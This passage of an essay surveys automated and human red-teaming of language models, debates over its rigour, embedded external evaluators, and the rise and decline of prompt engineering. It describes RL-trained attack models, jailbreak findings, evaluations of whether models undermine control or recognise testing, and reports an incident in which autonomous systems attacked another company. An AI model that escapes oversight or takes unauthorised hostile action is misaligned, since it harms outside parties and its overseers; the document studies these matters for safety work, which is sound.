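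The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's answer was offensive. To discourage mode collapse, they minimised a combined loss,

α × (distance from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in context distillation. A larger α keeps the questions more varied. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer, but 78% of them shared a single word. With α at 0.4, they were about as varied and as effective as questions that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project.

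Human and automated attacks also exposed different problems. Of the human attackers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first half a million model-written questions and at most 19% of those written after reinforcement learning. The automated method was therefore better at finding offensive answers that an ordinary user might trigger by accident with an innocent question.

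Automated testing also makes a negative result more useful. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate p is probably below about 3 / n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n. After half a million tests without a failure, a developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below six in a million. This partly answers Branwen's rule that failed prompts can't prove an absence, but the bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the tests, not to whatever else a determined person might try.

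### Deciding what to look for

Unlike a hobbyist, who can attack whatever seems interesting, a company with many products has to choose which ones to attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft chooses. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, before GPT-3 existed, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

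For each operation, the team works out a threat model, which describes the system, the person the testers are imitating, that person's methods, the weakness that lets them succeed and the resulting damage. For an assistant that summarises email, the person might be a scammer and the damage stolen data. The person can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm a system could do and working backwards to how it might happen. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' medical records in another, where a mistake could do far more harm. The model's abilities matter too, because there is little point in testing whether a small model will reveal dangerous expertise it doesn't have. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which the researchers warn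 can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

The prompters' methods have survived in this more formal setting. Some attacks developed by academic researchers use a model's internal mathematics to compute a harmful input, but these take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Microsoft's testers found that simple handwritten methods often worked as well or better. They quote a saying from an earlier study: "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer".

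Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, while a red team may discover a new one. When models became more persuasive, for example, their team connected one to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone scam. Once testers find a new kind of harm, they can write a benchmark for it.

### Is it security theatre?

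By 2023 governments were also relying on red-teaming. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned it eight times. Feffer and colleagues object that the order's definition leaves out nearly everything that would make it enforceable, including which risks to test for, who should do the testing and what to do with the results. They warn that presenting such a vague activity as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

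The six exercises examined included both companies' internal tests and public events. Many had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped this would encourage testers to explore widely, but testers with little time often returned to whatever had already worked.

One of the six was a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Attendees tested models from several companies in a single round, with limited time and no access to the models' inner workings. A public event can recruit people a company would not think to hire. But Feffer and colleagues note that crowds under time pressure, both at DEF CON and in Anthropic's experiment, tended to look for harms that were easy to produce. Risks that take longer to uncover may have gone untested.

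Reporting was just as uneven. Organisers published specific examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises, and a full set of attacks only from Anthropic's. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers, but not what expert testing had cost. A reader who hears that a model "passed red-teaming" may not know whether the testing took an afternoon or six months.

Companies have reasonable replies to some of this. Publishing a successful attack can help the next attacker, and some of the missing reports concerned national security. Ganguli and colleagues, who did publish, admitted that someone could also use their data to train a more harmful model. They also acknowledged that most organisations have strong reasons to keep embarrassing results to themselves. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do good work in private. A red team looking for unknown harms can't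 list them all beforehand.

None of these replies prevents a company from reporting who did the testing, how long they had, what access they had and what they did not test. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions that covers these points, as well as who will fix the problems and check that the fix works. Microsoft's threat models cover some of the questions about scope, but outsiders still have to take the company's word for the results.

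### The strain on testers

Red-teamers spend their workdays trying to get language models to produce cruel, violent or abusive text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. Unlike content moderators, who read harmful material that others have written, red-teamers often have to play a malicious person to draw it out. Pendse and colleagues look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, such as acting and conflict photography.

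Anthropic had taken some precautions in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues warned testers about what they might see and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it, and had a shared chat channel for support. In surveys, people reported few negative feelings and said they enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers' survey was optional, and anyone who found the task upsetting could have stopped. The results also come from short, voluntary tasks, so they can't show how people feel after a year of doing this full-time.

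### People, programs and outside assessors

In 2026 large developers use both people and programs for red-teaming. Microsoft's testers run many of their attacks through PyRIT, a free software framework the company built when it had too many products to test by hand, but they still choose the targets and judge what matters. OpenAI has an automated system called GPT-Red that improves through self-play, meaning it learns by competing against itself. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it acknowledged that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker and described several layers of protection along with continued testing.

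Outside experts have usually joined this process late. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, using the finished model, a "railfree" version and its raw chain of thought (METR 2026). METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that September that this was too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it pointed out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Its example was an incident earlier that year, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo said that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and many risks depend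 on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

After that incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine attempts to control them, and whether OpenAI could detect the relevant reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. The assessors are examining the tests as well as the model, which goes well beyond typing prompts into a finished chatbot.

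In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, whom Inie and colleagues also interviewed, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the groups seem to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks those conversations matter because employees can tell the assessors what the assessors have missed.

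OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of Apollo's findings should be able to learn what its staff could not examine, information that companies have often left out of their red-teaming reports.

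## How the craft spread, became a job and was absorbed into models

Most of what early users learned spread informally, through screenshots, forum posts and prompts that anyone could copy. A few skilled prompters became professional red-teamers. In 2023 employers began advertising for prompt engineers, and developers wrote their own prompting manuals. By 2026 much of the early advice was unnecessary, because companies had trained their models to do what users once had to ask for.

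### What got lost on the way

A screenshot showed a prompt and one reply, but usually not the temperature, the model version or how many replies the user had thrown away. A forum post could include these details, if the writer thought to add them. Some people shared only the prompt, and by March 2023 people could buy and sell prompts on a marketplace called PromptBase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$335,000 pay offered for 'AI whisperer' jobs in red-hot market* (2023). A buyer got the exact words but couldn't tell from them alone which ones mattered or whether they would work on another model. Courses and guides turned such prompts into general rules, often without the tests behind them.

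Henrik Karlsson's essay on using GPT-3 for research shows advice being passed on without its evidence in this way. Karlsson (2022) was unusually open about method, naming the model (text-davinci-002) and explaining that the printed answers were the best of several. Karlsson usually ran a prompt at least five times, starting at a temperature of zero and then raising it. But the essay also passes on a list of tips without any figures. One is to add "Answers by a SOTA AI" (state of the art) to the prompt, which Karlsson wrote reduces the error rate, but readers can't tell how many comparisons that claim was based on.

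Karlsson did check one claim from the forums. A LessWrong user had warned of "linguistic bubbles", in which someone who happens to use a creationist phrase gets creationist answers, replies in similar language and drifts further from the truth. When Karlsson asked about "irreducible complexity", a common creationist term, the model answered that no scientific evidence supported the argument. It endorsed the idea only when Karlsson wrote an elaborate prompt about an early pope having a drug-induced vision. But this model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the warning was right about the original GPT-3.

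The laser builders Collins studied could not learn their craft from written descriptions. Prompters had an advantage because they could copy a prompt perfectly, but they couldn't copy the judgement needed to write the next one. Karlsson quoted a debate between two thinkers that Cammarata had got out of GPT-3, and admitted to not being good enough at prompting to do the same.

### Skill and superstition

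Prompters could test an idea in seconds, so they quickly learned that a model copies the format of its examples and that the same prompt may give a different answer on a second run. But a good reply to a reworded prompt doesn't show that the rewording helped. To find out, a user also has to rerun the old prompt several times, which few people did.

As an invented example, suppose a prompt gets a good reply 60% of the time and adding a certain phrase makes no difference. A thousand people get a bad reply, add the phrase and try again. For 600 of them, the phrase seems to work. If 20% of those 600 post about it but only 2% of the other 400 do, readers will see 120 reports of success and 8 of failure. About 94% of the reports will be favorable, even though the phrase is useless and everyone has told the truth.

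The models also changed, so two people comparing notes on GPT-3 in 2021 may have been using different versions. Even the same prompt could give different results. *The Prompt Report* describes scores that varied by as much as 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, between runs at a temperature of zero.

Experienced users knew they didn't fully understand what they were doing. In February 2023, Willison (2023) told the Washington Post that prompting was like casting spells in fiction, where "nobody understands how the spells work".

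### Watching people prompt

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) saw these problems directly in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, which studied how people who were not AI experts wrote prompts. The participants drew broad conclusions from single results and expected the model to behave like a person. Both habits make sense in conversation. Someone who misunderstands an instruction once will probably misunderstand it again, but a language model may get it right on the next run.

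*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who used an AI assistant for help with software such as PowerPoint and Excel. Ten began with a generic question they might type into a search engine, such as "how to animate in Microsoft PowerPoint". Only two broke the task into steps, as prompting guides recommend, and got the output they wanted. Others often blamed themselves for not knowing the right words. Yet some called the guidelines unnecessary, and four were confident in their own prompts because the assistant accepted "any input". Unlike a programming language, which rejects a badly formed command, a chatbot replies to a vague request as fluently as to a precise one, so the user may not realise that the request was the problem.

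People who prompted at work were more persistent but not much more systematic. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (Desmond and Brachman, 2024) examined 57 sessions selected from an internal IBM platform where employees could try prompts on various models. The sessions, from August and September 2023, contained 1,523 edits and lasted 43 minutes on average. Half of the edits took 32 seconds or less.

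The most common edit was to reword part of the prompt without changing its meaning. In 22% of cases, users changed more than one thing before rerunning the prompt, and in about one edit in five they also changed the settings. Users often switched models too, trying three in a typical session. A user who changes the wording and the model together can't tell which change improved the answer.

About 11% of prompt edits undid or repeated an earlier one. Desmond and Brachman thought users might have forgotten what happened the first time. Users reversed 40% of their edits to instructions about what the model should do when it didn't have an answer and 18% of those to the model's role, but only 8 to 9% of those to the task description. Users may have found that the first two kinds of instruction made little difference or made the results worse.

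These figures come from hard cases, because Desmond and Brachman kept only sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited. That excluded anyone who got a good answer quickly. The records were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare beginners with experts.

### Fifty-eight techniques

By 2024 there were so many named techniques that researchers needed a catalogue. *The Prompt Report*, by Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, draws on 1,565 papers to define 33 terms and list 58 techniques for text and 40 for other media, such as images. A language model helped select the papers. In a check against human judgements, it found 75% of the relevant ones, so the catalogue probably has gaps.

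Schulhoff and colleagues listed techniques in their catalogue without claiming that they all work. They tested six techniques on 2,800 questions from the MMLU exam, using GPT-3.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples gave worse results than just asking the question, while worked examples that included the reasoning gave the best results.

They also recorded something that published papers usually leave out, the failed attempts. Schulhoff, who had written a widely used prompting guide, spent about 20 hours and 47 steps on a single prompt. It was meant to find posts on a Reddit support forum that expressed "entrapment", a feeling of being trapped that can precede a suicidal crisis. The team scored each version by

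F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged posts that trained human coders had also marked, and recall is the share of the coders' marked posts that the model flagged. The best prompt had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.86, for a score of 0.53.

Schulhoff had accidentally pasted an email about the project into that prompt twice. Removing the second copy lowered the score to 0.45, and so did changing the names in the email. *The Prompt Report* treats this as a sign that prompting is still a "black art". The drops may have been partly chance. Schulhoff had only 121 posts to develop the prompt on, and compared each change with the best score so far, which had probably benefited from luck.

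Schulhoff made a more serious mistake in trying to stop the model from flagging too many posts. He told it to flag only explicit statements of feeling trapped, but clinical experts who read the posts found that people often express the feeling indirectly. Missing someone at risk may also be much worse than raising a false alarm, so the prompt was getting better at the wrong task. DSPy, an automatic search program, then produced a prompt without the email or the mistaken instruction. It scored 0.55 on new posts, well above Schulhoff's prompts.

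### The prompt engineer

Companies had begun to pay for prompt engineering while researchers were cataloguing it. In January 2023 eFinancialCareers (2023) reported that Anthropic was advertising for a prompt engineer and librarian at a base salary of $250,000 to $335,000. By 9 March the range was $175,000 to $335,000, according to *Someone with a 'hacker spirit' can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023). The person would work out the best ways to prompt Anthropic's model and record them in a library and a set of tutorials. Hobbyists had been doing roughly the same work on forums without pay. Anthropic acknowledged in the advertisement, quoted by the blog Dewey B Strategic (2023), that the field was "arguably less than 2 years old" and that the job was therefore hard to fill.

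Boston Children's Hospital and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya also advertised for prompt engineers. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Albert Phelps, a history graduate at a unit of the consultancy Accenture, who typically wrote about five prompts a day and tested them in about 50 exchanges with ChatGPT. The best-paid jobs often went to people with doctorates in machine learning or ethics, or to founders of AI companies, and a recruiter put starting salaries at £40,000. Stories like Phelps's still encouraged the idea that anyone good with words could earn a fortune. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, already doubted that the demand would last.

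Searches for prompt engineer roles on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to People Matters. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that in a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, prompt engineer ranked second from last among the new roles their companies were considering. By April 2025 the Wall Street Journal was calling the job "basically obsolete". *Forget Prompt Engineering* (Crouse, 2025) explained that companies were instead training employees in all kinds of jobs to use AI.

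Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, counted job advertisements rather than searches, which reflect job seekers' interest more than employers' plans. On 7 April 2025 they collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries for prompt engineers and four established data and AI jobs. Of 20,662 postings, 72 were for prompt engineers, or about 0.35%. The prompt engineer postings asked for an unusual mix of skills, with communication almost as prominent as knowledge of AI. Vu and Oppenlaender concluded that prompting is a distinct skill but not a separate profession.

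They counted only jobs with "prompt engineer" in the title, so they missed people who did the same work under another name. They left out AI engineers, for example, because employers use that title for several different jobs. They also argued that demand was probably close to its peak in April 2025, because software agents had not yet begun to write many of their own prompts. That is hard to reconcile with the Indeed figures, which had peaked two years earlier, though employers may have lagged behind job seekers.

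Some specialised jobs did need the skill. In July 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, advertised for a senior prompt engineer, whose work would include elicitation, at a salary of £65,000 to £135,000.

### From prompts to context

Developers increasingly call their version of the work "context engineering", which Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) distinguishes from prompt engineering. When a user sends a message to an AI product, the software adds standing instructions, files, saved memories and tool descriptions, so the message may be only a small part of what the model receives. Context engineering means choosing that added material. The developer has to write it without knowing what the user will ask, so it can't be as specific as a prompt for one task.

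The practice is older than the name, since AI Dungeon's software was already assembling prompts in a similar way in 2020.

### When a trick becomes an error

A popular prompting trick shows developers something that users want and the model doesn't do by default. They can then train the next model to do it without being asked, much as Anthropic trained the effect of its 14 sample conversations into a model in 2021. After that, the trick adds little, and it can even do harm because the user is asking for more of what the model already does.

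Anthropic's advice for its current models shows how far this has gone. The table draws on the article about context and on Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* as of early December 2026.

| Old habit | Advice for newer Claude models |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to write out its reasoning | Rely on built-in reasoning; some models may refuse the request |
| Give it a detailed plan for solving the problem | A general request to think thoroughly often works better |
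| Write the first words of its reply | Claude 4.6 and later return an error |
| Put "CRITICAL" before an instruction to use a tool | Use ordinary wording, or some models will use the tool too often |
| Tell it to check its work | Still useful in general, but remove it for Opus 5, which already checks |
| Show it examples of how to use a tool | Design a clearer tool, because examples narrow what the model tries |

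One of the oldest tricks was to write the first words of the model's reply. Early users did this with GPT-3 by putting "A:" after a question, and developers later did it with Claude to get a particular format or skip an introduction. Anthropic says it ended this because newer models follow instructions well enough that most users no longer need it.

Anthropic's own programming assistant, Claude Code, had accumulated many such instructions. The company deleted more than 80% of the product's standing instructions for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Older models had needed it because their comments were often wrong. But the rule was wrong for complicated code, and it could conflict with a user's preference for documentation. Anthropic replaced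 it with an instruction to write code that resembles the code around it.

The older rules were not simply mistakes, because good advice for one model can be bad advice for another on sale at the same time. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the less capable Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received all 2,094 words of instructions, while the prompt for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. A finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on what the tests measure. A test that only runs the finished program won't detect worse comments in the code.

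Training also creates new habits for users to correct. Fable 5.2 sometimes works for a long time without reporting progress, so Anthropic suggests asking for regular updates. Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, and an instruction to avoid bullet points that was written for those models can make it leave out structure the reader needs. Anthropic now publishes nine guides to the quirks of particular models.

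Some early techniques have not been absorbed into models. Anthropic still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and recommends giving the model a role to focus its behaviour and tone. But it warns against using examples to show a model how to use tools, because the model may do better by working out its own approach.

Old advice stays online long after the models it was written for are gone. Bryson (2026), in *Most of What You Know About Prompting Is From 2023*, admits to spreading some of it, including capital letters and seven-step reasoning plans. Bryson now recommends rerunning a small set of test prompts whenever the model changes, which would supply the baseline most early prompters lacked. Bryson also points out that the new advice is weakened by coming from a company describing its own product.

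### Does the skill still matter?

In 2022 Sam Altman predicted that people would not be doing prompt engineering in five years, because they would tell a computer what they wanted in ordinary language. Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, presents the job's decline as support for this view, and notes that newer chatbots can ask users to clarify unclear requests. Models can also improve prompts themselves. TechSpot quoted Malcolm Frank, chief executive of TalentGenius, as saying that prompting had turned "from a job into a task". Claude Code's instructions have become shorter and DSPy has outperformed an expert, which also supports Altman's prediction.

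Others think the skill still matters. *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting published in August 2026, describes writing a good prompt as a systematic and skilful process that can challenge even experienced users. Anthropic's guide also treats prompting as work for the user. It compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organisation works, and suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague is confused, the model probably will be too.

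Exact wording also still matters in some products. Anthropic gives developers a passage about handling payments and tells them to copy it word for word. For questions about children's medicines, it supplies different passages for different models. Anthropic would not need to do this if it could rely on its models to understand any reasonable wording.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as prompting. Knowing a special phrase that makes a model reason, or stops it from answering a question with more questions, is much less useful than it was in 2020. It still helps to know what the task requires and to explain it to someone who lacks the background, because even a better model can't supply facts that only the user has. Schulhoff's most important mistake was an instruction to look for the wrong thing, which rephrasing could not have fixed.

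It is less clear how much practice helps an ordinary user. The studies of people struggling with prompts used models from 2023 or earlier, which were worse than current ones at inferring what a user meant. A better test would give practised and unpractised users the same tasks on a current model, and have judges compare the results without knowing who wrote the prompts.
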